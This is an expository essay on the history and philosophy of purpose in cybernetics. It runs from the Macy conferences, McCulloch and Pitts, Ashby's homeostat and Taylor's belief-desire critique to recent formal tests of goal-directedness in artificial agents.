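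The word "teleology" had a short revival before it disappeared, as shown by three meeting titles that the American Society for Cybernetics lists in *The Macy Conferences*. Bateson organised a special meeting on "Teleological Mechanisms in Society" in September 1946, and the second Macy conference, in October, was called "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems". Immediately after it, the social scientist Lawrence Frank arranged a conference at the New York Academy of Sciences called "Teleological Mechanisms". The speakers were Wiener, McCulloch, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson and W. K. Livingston, a surgeon who studied pain. The Academy published their papers in 1948.

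Frank had told the first Macy conference that the shared ideas needed a more general language than any one discipline's. In his foreword to the 1948 papers, he presented "teleological mechanisms" as a way to escape older mechanistic explanations, which he thought inadequate for organisms and personalities that regulate and direct themselves. He treated feedback, servomechanism and circular process as expressions of much the same idea.

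By then the Macy group had already dropped the word. From October 1947 its title was "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". In March 1949 Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from Vienna whom the group had asked to edit its proceedings, found this title daunting and suggested "cybernetics". Wiener had made that word from the Greek for "steersman" for his 1948 book. The members agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears. The new name was practical because people could use it without defending final causes, and could attend for years without taking any position about purpose.

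### What gives a machine an end

McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts gave the fullest statement of the circuit view in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a paper they prepared for the New York Academy conference. They wrote that the conference had considered what makes a machine have an end at all and what determines which end it has.

Their answer to the first was activity in closed circuits. They pointed out that French physiologists had defined the reflex this way by 1850. A change in some part of the body sends a disturbance to the spinal cord, and the cord sends it back to the same part, where it diminishes, stops or reverses the change. They observed that a governor does the same for a steam engine, closing the steam valve when the engine speeds up so that it slows down.

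McCulloch had put the point more strongly the year before in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), where he writes that a circuit "must be closed for its activity to be purposive", whether its feedback is positive or negative ("regenerative or degenerative"). This is broader than the 1943 definition, which reserved "teleological" for negative feedback. In the later paper, McCulloch and Pitts again treat negative feedback as the kind that regulates, but only while the loop gain is below one. Above that, they write, feedbacks "cease to subserve their proper ends". The phrase implies that a circuit still has its end when it fails to serve it, so the patient who spills his water still has drinking as his end.

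McCulloch and Pitts also thought they could defend Aristotle's idea of an inner end. They compared it with potential energy, which physicists use to state a law although nobody supposes that it does anything. Similarly, the future bird is the end of the process in an egg, but it does not act on the egg. They said Thomas Aquinas turned this modest idea into a hierarchy of final causes that led up to God.

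They divided negative feedback devices into three kinds:

- **Homeostatic** devices keep some internal quantity constant. The physiologist Walter Cannon, with whom Rosenblueth worked at Harvard, had coined "homeostasis" for the way the body does this with its temperature, for example.
- **Servo** devices have a reference value, the value to which the system tries to bring the quantity it senses, that something outside the circuit can change. The helmsman changes it for a ship's steering engine when he turns the wheel.
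- **Appetitive** devices have circuits that pass through the world outside the system. Reaching for a pencil under the guidance of the eyes is an example.

McCulloch and Pitts called these distinctions "a bit arbitrary", and they do overlap. A target-seeking torpedo is appetitive, since its circuit runs through the water and the ship, but it would also be a servo device if its crew could radio it a new target. Still, the list removes the 1943 definition's difficulty with thermostats, because a thermostat clearly qualifies if the criterion is a closed circuit.

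### What determines which end it has

The second answer was that a machine's possible ends are the things it can compute from the differences it can detect. McCulloch and Pitts explained this with a simplified nerve cell that, at any moment, either fires or does not. Suppose a cell C can receive signals from two sources, A and B. At a given moment, A alone may send a signal, or B alone, or both, or neither. If C fires only when excited, it must stay silent when neither does. In each of the other three cases it may fire or not, depending on its connections, so C can depend on A and B in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

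If the network also has a steady background of excitation, or activity that has been circulating since some earlier stimulus, C can fire when neither signal arrives. An animal that leaves its burrow only when there is neither light nor noise would need a cell like this. The number of ways C can respond to the two signals rises to 2⁴ = 16, which covers every logical combination of two statements. McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a network with memory and enough cells can detect any combination of stimuli in time and space.

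An engineer can tell from this which ends a machine could pursue, but not which of them it will pursue. A thermostat that senses only temperature cannot keep a room at a chosen humidity, however its circuit is wired. But with one light sensor and one motor, an engineer can build either a machine that approaches a lamp or one that moves away from it. Both machines detect the same differences in light, and they differ only in whether the circuit makes the motor increase or reduce the light reaching the sensor. A complete answer would also need the direction of the connections.

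### Rats with circular preferences

An organism contains many such circuits, and they can trigger conflicting actions. An animal that swallowed and inhaled at once would choke, so one circuit must be able to inhibit the other. The inhibited circuit often stays active. McCulloch and Pitts suggest that this is why a postponed need can return more urgently the next day. They also describe some disorders as diseases of the interaction between circuits rather than of any single circuit.

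McCulloch and Pitts argued in two steps that the circuits do not settle their conflicts by comparing amounts of some common quantity. The first was that the ends of different circuits may be quantities of different kinds. One circuit controls a temperature and another a pressure, and no number of degrees equals a number of pounds per square inch. This proves little, because a common scale of value needs only a consistent ranking. People exchange bread for hours of work without any common physical unit.

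The second step concerned rats deprived of both food and sex until half chose one and half the other. If value had a single scale, these rats should accept the same amount of punishment to get either, but McCulloch and Pitts report that they accept far more for sex. They also report that rats hungry enough for almost all of them to prefer food to sex also prefer sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food.

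No assignment of numbers can represent those three preferences. If *F*, *S* and *P* are the values of food, sex and avoiding pain, then *F* must exceed *S*, *S* must exceed *P*, and *P* must exceed *F*, which would make *F* greater than itself.

McCulloch's 1945 paper had already shown how a nervous system could produce such a circle of preferences. If an animal's ends form a strict ranking, the circuit for each end inhibits all those below it, and the whole network can be drawn on a sheet of paper without crossing lines. If A inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A, some lines must cross, and the simplest surface that avoids the crossing is that of a doughnut. Six nerve cells are enough to form this circular arrangement, which McCulloch called a heterarchy. He denied that an animal with circular preferences is inconsistent, since it may choose the same way every time, and he concluded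 that no theory based on a scale of values could predict its choices.

The network shows that circular preferences are possible, but it is less certain that any individual rat has them, because McCulloch and Pitts name no experimenter, give no numbers, and base their claim on groups of rats. A group's preferences can be circular even when no member's are. Suppose one rat ranks food first, then sex, then avoiding pain. A second ranks sex, avoiding pain, food, and a third ranks avoiding pain, food, sex. Each rat is consistent, yet two of the three prefer food to sex, two prefer sex to avoiding pain, and two prefer avoiding pain to food. A consistent rat can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the group result proves that some individual rats have circular preferences only if the percentages of rats holding each preference add up to more than 200. The total would exceed 200 if almost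 all the rats held each preference, but McCulloch and Pitts say "almost all" only about the choice between food and sex.

McCulloch still held this position in 1951, when the statistician Leonard Savage presented his theory of decision to the eighth Macy conference. The theory used a single measure of utility, and McCulloch objected that choices don't usually reduce to one dimension. If he was right, an animal may have no single purpose even when each of its circuits has a definite end. An observer who recorded only the animal's choices would then be looking for a ranking that doesn't exist. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that "we must look to the mechanism", a very different approach from the method of 1943.

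They hoped to extend the theory to ecology and human societies, where organisms themselves are links in a circuit. They admitted they did not yet know whether negative feedback explains the stability and apparent purposes of groups. To find out, they wanted long series of records of people's decisions, actions and opinions, which they expected to take years to collect.

### Ashby's essential variables

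In all these examples, an engineer or evolution has already provided a circuit that opposes the error. An animal that learns has to acquire such a circuit, and McCulloch and Pitts could only guess how. They supposed that an animal facing a new problem behaves randomly at first, that success ends the activity, and that the nerve cells then keep whatever connections they had at that moment, but McCulloch saw no way to prove this.

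The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that works on a similar principle. His *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) takes as its standard problem a kitten that meets an open fire. At first the kitten may paw at the flames, stalk them or walk into them. When it is older, it sits where the warmth is moderate, moves closer as the fire burns low, and jumps away from a falling coal. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could change in this way, and why the change is usually for the better.

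He refused to explain any action by the advantage it would later bring. He assumed that an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical state at that moment allows nothing else. Appealing to the later advantage would also be circular, since he was trying to explain where seemingly goal-directed behaviour comes from.

Ashby therefore needed a definition of "better" that did not refer to purpose. An animal survives only if certain quantities, which he called essential variables, stay within limits. For example, the concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too low, the adrenal glands make the liver release sugar, and the animal grows hungry and eats. When it rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the muscles and skin take up sugar, and the kidneys excrete some. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it kept the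 essential variables within their limits. The older cat's behaviour is adaptive because it keeps the temperature of the cat's skin within limits.

The definition covers behaviour inside and outside the body. Ashby observes that a thirsty fish need only swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search for a river and find a way down to it. He regards these as two ends of a continuous series. He also goes through the parts of a motor car, arguing that its roof keeps the driver's skin dry and its springs reduce the stress on his bones.

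### The homeostat

Ashby's machine, the homeostat, consisted of four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The magnet's position determined the electric current that the unit sent to the other three, and the currents it received from them pushed its own magnet. Every unit therefore affected the others and, through them, itself.

The magnet's deflection was the unit's essential variable. Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which set how strongly and in which direction incoming current acted on the magnet. Ashby had chosen these settings at random. The switch did not move while the magnet stayed near the centre. If the magnet went past a fixed limit, the switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet stayed within bounds. With four switches, the machine had 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 possible settings.

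A simplified version with two units shows why the settings matter. Let *x* and *y* be the deflections of the two magnets. At each step a magnet returns halfway to the centre by itself, and it also receives a push from the other unit:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.5 *x*(*t*) + *b* *y*(*t*)

*y*(*t* + 1) = 0.5 *y*(*t*) + *c* *x*(*t*)

If *b* and *c* are both 0.6 and both magnets start at 1, they move to 1.1, then to 1.21, and keep moving away from the centre. If *c* is −0.6, they swing back and forth a little and settle at the centre. If *b* is also −0.6 and the magnets start at 1 and −1, they move to 1.1 and −1.1 and keep moving away from the centre in opposite directions. So −0.6 is a good value for *c* when *b* is 0.6 but not when *b* is −0.6.

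Ashby thought the central difficulty about brains was that no part of the nervous system can be correct by itself, because its correctness depends on what the other parts and the surroundings are doing. In his example, an engine-driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, but if he moves to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. The homeostat deals with this difficulty without identifying which part is at fault. It changes its settings whenever a magnet leaves its limits, and the only settings that last are those that suit the whole. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnets might swing out of bounds. The switches would then step, and the machine would usually settle into an arrangement that worked with the reversed connection.

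Ashby believed that this removed the conflict between mechanism and purpose. The switches step because a magnet has crossed a limit, not in order to make the machine stable, and they stop when no magnet crosses one. He compared the process to natural selection. Just as animals that die cannot breed, unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves, and the stable ones remain. The result looks like a search for a goal, although each trial is random and nothing in the machine represents the arrangement it will end up with.

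This is an advance on a thermostat, which its maker has to connect the right way round. But Ashby built the homeostat's limits into it. An animal's limits depend on what its body can survive, so they are more plausibly its own, but survival is then the only purpose the theory allows for. Ashby saw this problem. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and replied that the question was not easily answered and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

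Stability may also be too easy to achieve. Ashby quotes Pavlov's remark that every material system, whether a stone or an animal, lasts only while its internal forces balance the external ones. Ashby accepts that stability would mean little in an inert system, but says it matters in the brain because the brain is so active. In *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, Malapi-Nelson (2015) argues that Ashby helped bring about the collapse of cybernetics by extending the idea of a machine to learning and adaptation.

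### The objection about learning

Ashby presented the homeostat to the ninth Macy conference in March 1952, where Bigelow and Pitts pressed him to explain how it learns. The American Society for Cybernetics finds it ironic that Bigelow was dissatisfied with a machine that did the right thing from the outside, because only a year earlier he and Rosenblueth had attacked a speaker, Herbert Birch, for using mentalist notions such as anticipation and intention to define true communication among animals.

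This is less ironic than it looks, because Bigelow and Pitts could have based their complaint on behaviour alone. A cat that has learned about fires does better at the next fire, but the homeostat does no better at its next problem because it discards its old settings when it searches for new ones. If Ashby reversed a connection, let the machine settle, and then restored the connection, the machine might have to start its search again, with no trace of the earlier solution.

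The method also becomes very slow if good settings are rare. Suppose only one of the 390,625 settings is stable and each trial takes three seconds. If a failure anywhere makes all four switches jump to new positions at random, the machine will need about 390,625 trials on average, or nearly two weeks. If each unit could find its own correct position and keep it while the others went on searching, the machine would need at most 25 trials, or 75 seconds.

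In *Design for a Brain*, published the same year, Ashby conceded that his principle was inadequate for systems in which every part constantly affects every other. To fix this, he added variables he called part-functions, which stay constant for stretches of time and so temporarily divide the system into separate pieces. One piece can then adapt while the others keep their earlier adaptations.

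## Purpose as belief and desire

Tracing the circuits did not satisfy critics who thought purpose belongs to minds. Richard Taylor of Brown University made their case in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". The issue contained his criticism of that paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder in which Taylor explained purpose in terms of what an agent wants and believes.

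### A motionless object that behaves

Taylor began with the 1943 paper's definitions. The paper counted any outwardly detectable change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor pointed out that, by this definition, a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. A statue in a square, for example, changes position relative to every pedestrian who walks past.

This objection does little to weaken the cyberneticians' account. They had already admitted that the word "behavior" was too broad, and their next step, separating active from passive behavior, excludes the statue because it supplies none of the energy for the change.

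Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more serious. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final correlation with something else but, as Taylor noted, uses the word "correlation" only once and never explains it. In the loose sense, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relation. In a stricter sense, that relation must be constant, like the one between the two hands of a clock. Taylor assumed that Rosenblueth and colleagues meant the loose sense, and added that the stricter one would not change their argument.

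In the loose sense, almost anything that stops has reached a correlation with something. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* ("On the Philosophical Content of the Cybernetic Concept of 'Inner Goal'"), gives the example of a wall clock that stops at eleven. The 1943 paper had denied that a clock moves toward any final condition, but a clock that breaks down does reach one. It ran on its own spring, so its behaviour was active, and its hands now have a definite position at a definite time. Rózsahegyi explains that the cyberneticians still wouldn't count this as a goal, because we can't infer anything about how the clock had been running from the hour at which it stopped.

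That is a sensible answer, but it adds the condition that the final state must help to explain the behaviour that led to it. Feedback meets this condition, since the remaining error controls what the object does. But the 1943 paper also called some behaviour without feedback purposeful, and for that behaviour the words "final condition" and "correlation" are not enough to exclude the stopped clock.

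Taylor's own restatement of negative feedback has a similar gap, because it leaves out the goal. He suggested that an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it "to oppose whatever it is doing". A runner fits this description, because running tires him and slows him down, but he isn't running in order to slow down. Taylor offered his version as another way to express the 1943 idea, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined the error relative to "a relatively specific goal".

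### The car and its driver

According to Rózsahegyi, Rosenblueth and Wiener kept their position in the reply and tried to make it more precise. They insisted that an investigator should recognise purpose from the nature of the act, without examining or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. They also held that the purposes of a machine's designers are irrelevant to whether the machine has a purpose. They rebuked Taylor for attacking their conception of purpose without offering his own.

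Their main example was a car following a man along a road, steered by either a person or a mechanism. Given this example, anyone who wants to treat the two cars differently has to justify the distinction. A driver has feelings and a mechanism presumably doesn't, but this doesn't help predict where either car will go next, and the man has the same reason to jump aside in both cases.

The example is flawed, though, because Rosenblueth and Wiener specified the purpose before they asked how to analyse the behaviour. As *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes it, the car follows the man "with the clear purpose of running him down". If the purpose is clear from the car's movements, it is equally clear whoever is steering, but Taylor doubted that the movements made it clear.

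In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also observed that a light-sensitive servomechanism may have the goal of seeking light or avoiding it, so the goal cannot simply be the light. But Rózsahegyi finds that they were inconsistent about this, because in other examples they treated an object as the goal. A torpedo's goal was the source of the sound it followed, and a mechanical dog's goal was the rabbit it chased.

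Rózsahegyi traces the confusion to a difficulty that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1963. Signals from the goal are supposed to guide the behaviour, but a final state comes after the behaviour, so it cannot send them. Scheffler concluded that the goal must be the object that sends the signals. Rózsahegyi answers that the goal is a relation between the machine and that object, and that the machine's internal structure determines how it responds to the signals. Her account fits the light-seeking and light-avoiding machines better, since reaching a lamp and getting away from it are different relations to the same lamp.

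### Wanting an outcome and expecting an act to produce it

In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he should have stated his own view, but he did not accept that leaving it out had weakened his criticisms. A critic can show that a definition covers the wrong things before he has a better one.

Taylor then used his opponents' example of the car against them. As Rózsahegyi reports the argument, someone who sees a car close in on a pedestrian, and even hit him, cannot tell from this what the driver's purpose was. The driver may have meant to run the man over, or only to frighten him, or may have hit him by accident because the brakes failed. Taylor concluded that purpose involves more than behaviour, and that a person must also have, before acting, a desire and a belief about some future state of affairs.

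On his account, an act is purposive if the agent's desire for an outcome, together with the belief that the act will bring it about, explains the act. Some variations on the car show why he needs each part:

- A driver wants to kill his enemy, believes that steering at the man ahead will do it, and steers at him. He runs the man down on purpose.
- A driver wants to kill his enemy and hits him in thick fog without knowing that anyone is there. He gets the outcome he wanted, but he had no belief that driving on would produce it, so he did not do it on purpose.
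- A driver whose brakes have failed believes that he is about to hit a stranger. He has the belief without the desire.

Taylor's account also avoids final causes, because the desire and the belief exist before the act, even if the outcome never follows. Like the cyberneticians, he could explain a failed attempt without supposing that the future influences the present, but he used states of mind instead of an error signal.

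The three explanations of the car's approach show that one stretch of behaviour may not be enough to identify its purpose, but they leave open whether more behaviour would be. If the man crossed the road several times and the car turned after him each time, failed brakes would not explain the turning. It would be harder to tell a driver who wants to kill the man from one who wants to frighten him, because they may differ only in what they would do in the last few metres. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that this is still a difference in behaviour, although the observer may never see it.

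The two sides disagree most sharply about the mechanical car. For Rosenblueth and Wiener, it has a purpose if its movements depend on the man's in the right way. For Taylor, it has no purpose of its own unless it also has desires and beliefs. Without them, the only purposes involved are those of the people who built it or sent it out. A court deciding whom to punish would ask Taylor's questions, but Rosenblueth and Wiener's would be more useful to an engineer trying to stop the car.

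### Looking for something that doesn't exist

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" if an object is to attain it. Taylor's counterexample was a man searching for the philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. He may devote his life to the search, but no signals can reach him from a stone that doesn't exist. Scheffler added the case of someone who aims to become humbler every day, which also has no target object.

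Both cases are easy for Taylor. The alchemist wants the stone and believes that his next experiment will produce it.

The cyberneticians could draw an answer from Rózsahegyi's analysis of machines. She argues that a servomechanism is guided by a reference signal, a physical quantity that the machine compares with the results of its action. An outside object matters only because it can carry such a signal. Similarly, the alchemist may have no stone to guide him, but he can test what he makes. He drops each new product into molten lead, sees that the lead hasn't changed, and goes back to his furnace. The difference between the result he got and the one he sought controls what he does next.

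This preserves the role of feedback in the alchemist's search, but it places the goal inside the agent, where an observer who studies only outward behaviour cannot observe it directly. Rózsahegyi doesn't use the argument to defend the 1943 definition as a general account of purpose. She thinks that explaining what a machine's reference signal stands for requires referring to the human activity the machine serves. She regards feedback as a special principle for studying such machines, and says that Taylor and Scheffler were wrong to criticise it as if it were a criterion for purpose in general. But they had good reason to read it that way, since Rosenblueth and Wiener applied it to people and animals as well as machines.

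### Two earlier versions of the dispute

Taylor wrote that a paper by the American philosopher C. J. Ducasse had suggested the belief-and-desire account to him. The paper, *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1925, though Taylor dates it to 1926), was a reply to the psychologist E. R. Guthrie. Ducasse agreed with Guthrie that teleological explanation is more respectable than people often think, but found Guthrie's distinction between mechanism and teleology much too loose.

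Taylor also denied that the cyberneticians' view was new. He said the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in a 1917 paper, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* first explains why reaching a remarkable final state is not enough to make a process purposive. A moving body slows to rest, cooling water turns to ice, and the energy of the universe gradually becomes incapable of doing work, though nobody thinks this last change happens on purpose. We notice these end states because they are new or because they matter to us, but they play no special part in determining what came before.

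He then describes a more promising kind of process, which he calls complementary adjustment. If *E* is the effect of the environment on a system, *R* the effect of the system's response and *C* a constant result, then

*E* + *R* = *C*

In the simplest case *C* is zero. If a cold wind would lower the temperature of a house by three degrees and the furnace raises it by three, the two effects cancel. *C* may also be the next step in an orderly series, as when a growing organism approaches maturity.

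Perry distinguished this from stability alone. A candle flame recovers its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped and the original causes are working as before. The flame does nothing to counteract the wind, whereas a house with a furnace and a thermostat counteracts the wind's cooling. Perry thought such a mechanism was proved by responses that regularly match varying disturbances, which is close to how an observer would test for feedback. He also anticipated Rosenblueth and Wiener in treating the designer as irrelevant, since he saw no reason why a thermostat could not have arisen in nature. He required the responding organism to have its own reserve of energy, which the environment merely releases, a condition similar to the 1943 paper's condition for active behaviour.

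Taylor's phrase "virtually identical" is fair for the thermostat but too strong for the whole theory. Perry's formula also covers a bird that flies south before winter has chilled it. The bird is preventing a disturbance rather than correcting one, so complementary adjustment is broader than negative feedback.

Perry had no absolute objection to calling any of this purpose, remarking that the important thing is "to distinguish principles, and not to label them". But he preferred to reserve the word for adjustment that can be modified. In the automatic kind, he argued, the response occurs because of the stimulus, and the constant result is merely the rule that connects stimulus and response. We could say that a response occurs because of its result only in a system where the response occurs if it leads to that result and otherwise does not.

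The thermostat does more than the first part of this argument implies. A furnace that responded only to a sensor in the wind would replace the three degrees the wind removed, but the room would stay cold if somebody also opened a window. An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which depends on the wind, the window and the heat the furnace has already supplied, so its response depends on the result so far.

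Perry required that an action depend on the result to come, and the thermostat's action still does not. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to a cooler. When the room falls below the setting, the thermostat starts the cooler, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps the cooler running. The thermostat switches on the cooler whether or not doing so will warm the room.

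Taylor requires a belief that the act will bring about the outcome, and nothing in a thermostat corresponds to that belief, though we could compare its setting to a desire for a temperature and its reading to a belief about the present temperature. Ashby's homeostat comes nearer because it abandons any arrangement that lets its magnets leave their limits, which partly meets Perry's condition. But the arrangement has to fail first, whereas someone with a belief about what an act will do can reject the act without trying it.

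### Dogs, amoebas and collapsing chairs

If purpose requires belief and desire, creatures that have neither have no purposes. How many creatures this excludes depends on what counts as a belief, and Taylor used the word broadly. If a man sits on a chair and it collapses, for example, we may say he believed it would hold him, even though he had not thought about the chair. Taylor treated desires similarly.

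On this reading, a dog that scratches at a door can believe that scratching will get the door opened, without putting the thought into words. But it is hard to decide which things can have such tacit beliefs. The 1943 paper classed an amoeba moving toward a source as purposeful. If the amoeba tacitly believes that moving this way will bring it to the source, it is hard to see why a torpedo doesn't tacitly believe that turning its rudder will bring it to the ship. If neither has any beliefs, Taylor must say that the amoeba has no purpose.

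The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that the concepts of belief and desire apply by degree, strongly to people and apes and less strongly to monkeys, while animals below these have only weaker analogues of beliefs and desires. He expects a theory of belief and desire to be part of a broader theory of goals. In the later *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the basic idea is still close to Taylor's, that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. But if Bennett is right about the order, we need to know what it is for behaviour to have a goal, which is the question Rosenblueth and Wiener were trying to answer, before we can say which goal-directed systems also have beliefs.

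Other philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* defines acting purposively as fitting one's actions to a purpose in whatever way one can, which includes the actions of infants, dogs and rats. It distinguishes purposive actions that rely on information without reflection from those done for reasons. Tugby goes further, writing that the thermostats and snake plants in his home are arguably goal-directed systems.

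Taylor's account works best for actions done for reasons, and it distinguishes the murderous driver from the unlucky one better than anything in the 1943 paper does. It is less convincing as a definition of all purpose, because it either excludes many simple animals or broadens the meaning of "belief" until an observer can attribute beliefs to anything that behaves suitably. The second option is close to the cyberneticians' method, as the example of the man in the chair shows, since we learn what he believed by watching him sit down.

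### Knowing what one is about to do

Taylor had another objection that does not depend on animals. He remarked in a note that an agent does not have to infer his purpose by observing his own behaviour. A woman who leaves her house to catch a train knows where she is going before she takes a step, while her neighbour has to see which way she turns and may still guess wrong.

This is a difficulty for the method that Rosenblueth and Wiener defended. If an investigator must recognise purpose from the nature of the act, it is unclear how the woman can recognise her own purpose before she acts. The 1943 paper had itself relied on this kind of knowledge when it used people's awareness of their own voluntary actions to argue that purpose is more than an arbitrary interpretation.

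This is much less of a difficulty for the idea that purposes work by feedback. A system that compares its progress with a reference value must have that value before it moves. An engineer could build a torpedo that reports its target while still in the tube, without needing to measure its own course. The woman might likewise have access to whatever in her brain will guide her to the station. Whether such access amounts to knowledge is a further question, but the feedback theory does not rule it out.

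Taylor allows for tacit desires, which also limits the objection. If a man can have a desire he has never thought about, he may not know all his purposes the way the woman knows hers. Someone who believes he corrects his colleagues only to help them may notice, after some years, that he never does it unless their manager is in the room.

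## How recent work on artificial agents defines goal-directedness

Taylor attributed a belief about a chair to a man after watching him sit down in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general account of mental states on attributions of this kind. In his view, an observer is justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system will do. Dennett calls this method of prediction the intentional stance and applies it to people, animals and machines.

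Researchers who study artificial agents have turned his idea into formal definitions of goal-directedness. A system that competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend may be dangerous, so these researchers want to know which systems pursue goals and how strongly.

### When a goal makes prediction easier

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, contrast the intentional stance with what Dennett calls the physical stance, in which an observer predicts from the laws of physics and the physical make-up of the thing. They discuss three of his examples:

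- If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola instead of some other path. Newton's laws give the parabola directly, so the goal adds nothing.
- We can describe a thermostat by a rule (start heating if the temperature is below the setting) or by a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). The two descriptions are about equally simple, and Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.
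- A game-playing computer invites the intentional stance much more strongly. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted that this was vague. Dennett adds the requirement that attributing a goal must help the observer predict the system's behaviour. He uses Taylor's vocabulary of belief and desire, but applies it as an outside observer, as Rosenblueth and Wiener applied theirs.

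### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned this standard into a calculation. The observer records only a system's inputs and outputs, as in the 1943 method, and compares two kinds of description. A "device" description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually does whatever best achieves it.

The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds. Let *A* be the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the behaviour that the observer then saw, and let *D* be the same for the device descriptions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is

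*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

In the general version of the theory, simpler descriptions start with more weight. Each extra bit needed to write a description down halves its starting weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a rule that determines the triangle's next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such rules. In an agent description, the triangle heads for one of the four balloons. Both kinds of description allow for occasional departures from the rule or the best route.

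The table gives −ln *D* and −ln *A* for some of the paths. A smaller number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

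On the path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85. Since *e*^6.85 is about 940, the agent description predicted the path about 940 times better, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or about 0.999. The triangle that reached the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to lead there.

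The circling triangle resembles the clock in the 1943 paper, which moves in an orderly way but not toward any final condition. Orseau and colleagues classify the triangle as a device because a simple rule predicts its circling much better than a goal does.

But their verdicts depend on which descriptions the observer considers. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14 on this path, worse than the device description's 64.49. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals, its score improved to 30.30, and the same path was now classified as an agent's. Another triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues grant that someone might say it wanted to avoid the walls, but their agent descriptions included only the four balloons as goals. They accept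 that their probability is subjective and reflects what the observer already knows.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. An observer might mistake it for an agent whose goal is to reduce the flow of water, since it could hardly do better at that. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

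Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. They list cybernetics among earlier accounts of agents, citing Ashby and Wiener for the idea that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. They say their definition can be read as an alternative to this idea or an elaboration of it.

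Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

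0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it the cheese with probability 0.30. Now let the experimenter put the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1. Choosing right then yields

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

and choosing left yields 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese, and knows about the change, will switch to the left.

The experimenter could also change the floor, so that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose:

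| Chance of moving the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse with a habit of going right would choose right in all four conditions. A mouse that wanted to be in the right-hand square, perhaps because it is warmer, would choose right on the ordinary floor and left on the altered one, wherever the cheese was. Only a mouse that wanted the cheese would choose the cheese's side on the ordinary floor and the opposite side on the altered one. All three mice would behave identically under the original conditions, so the experimenter has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

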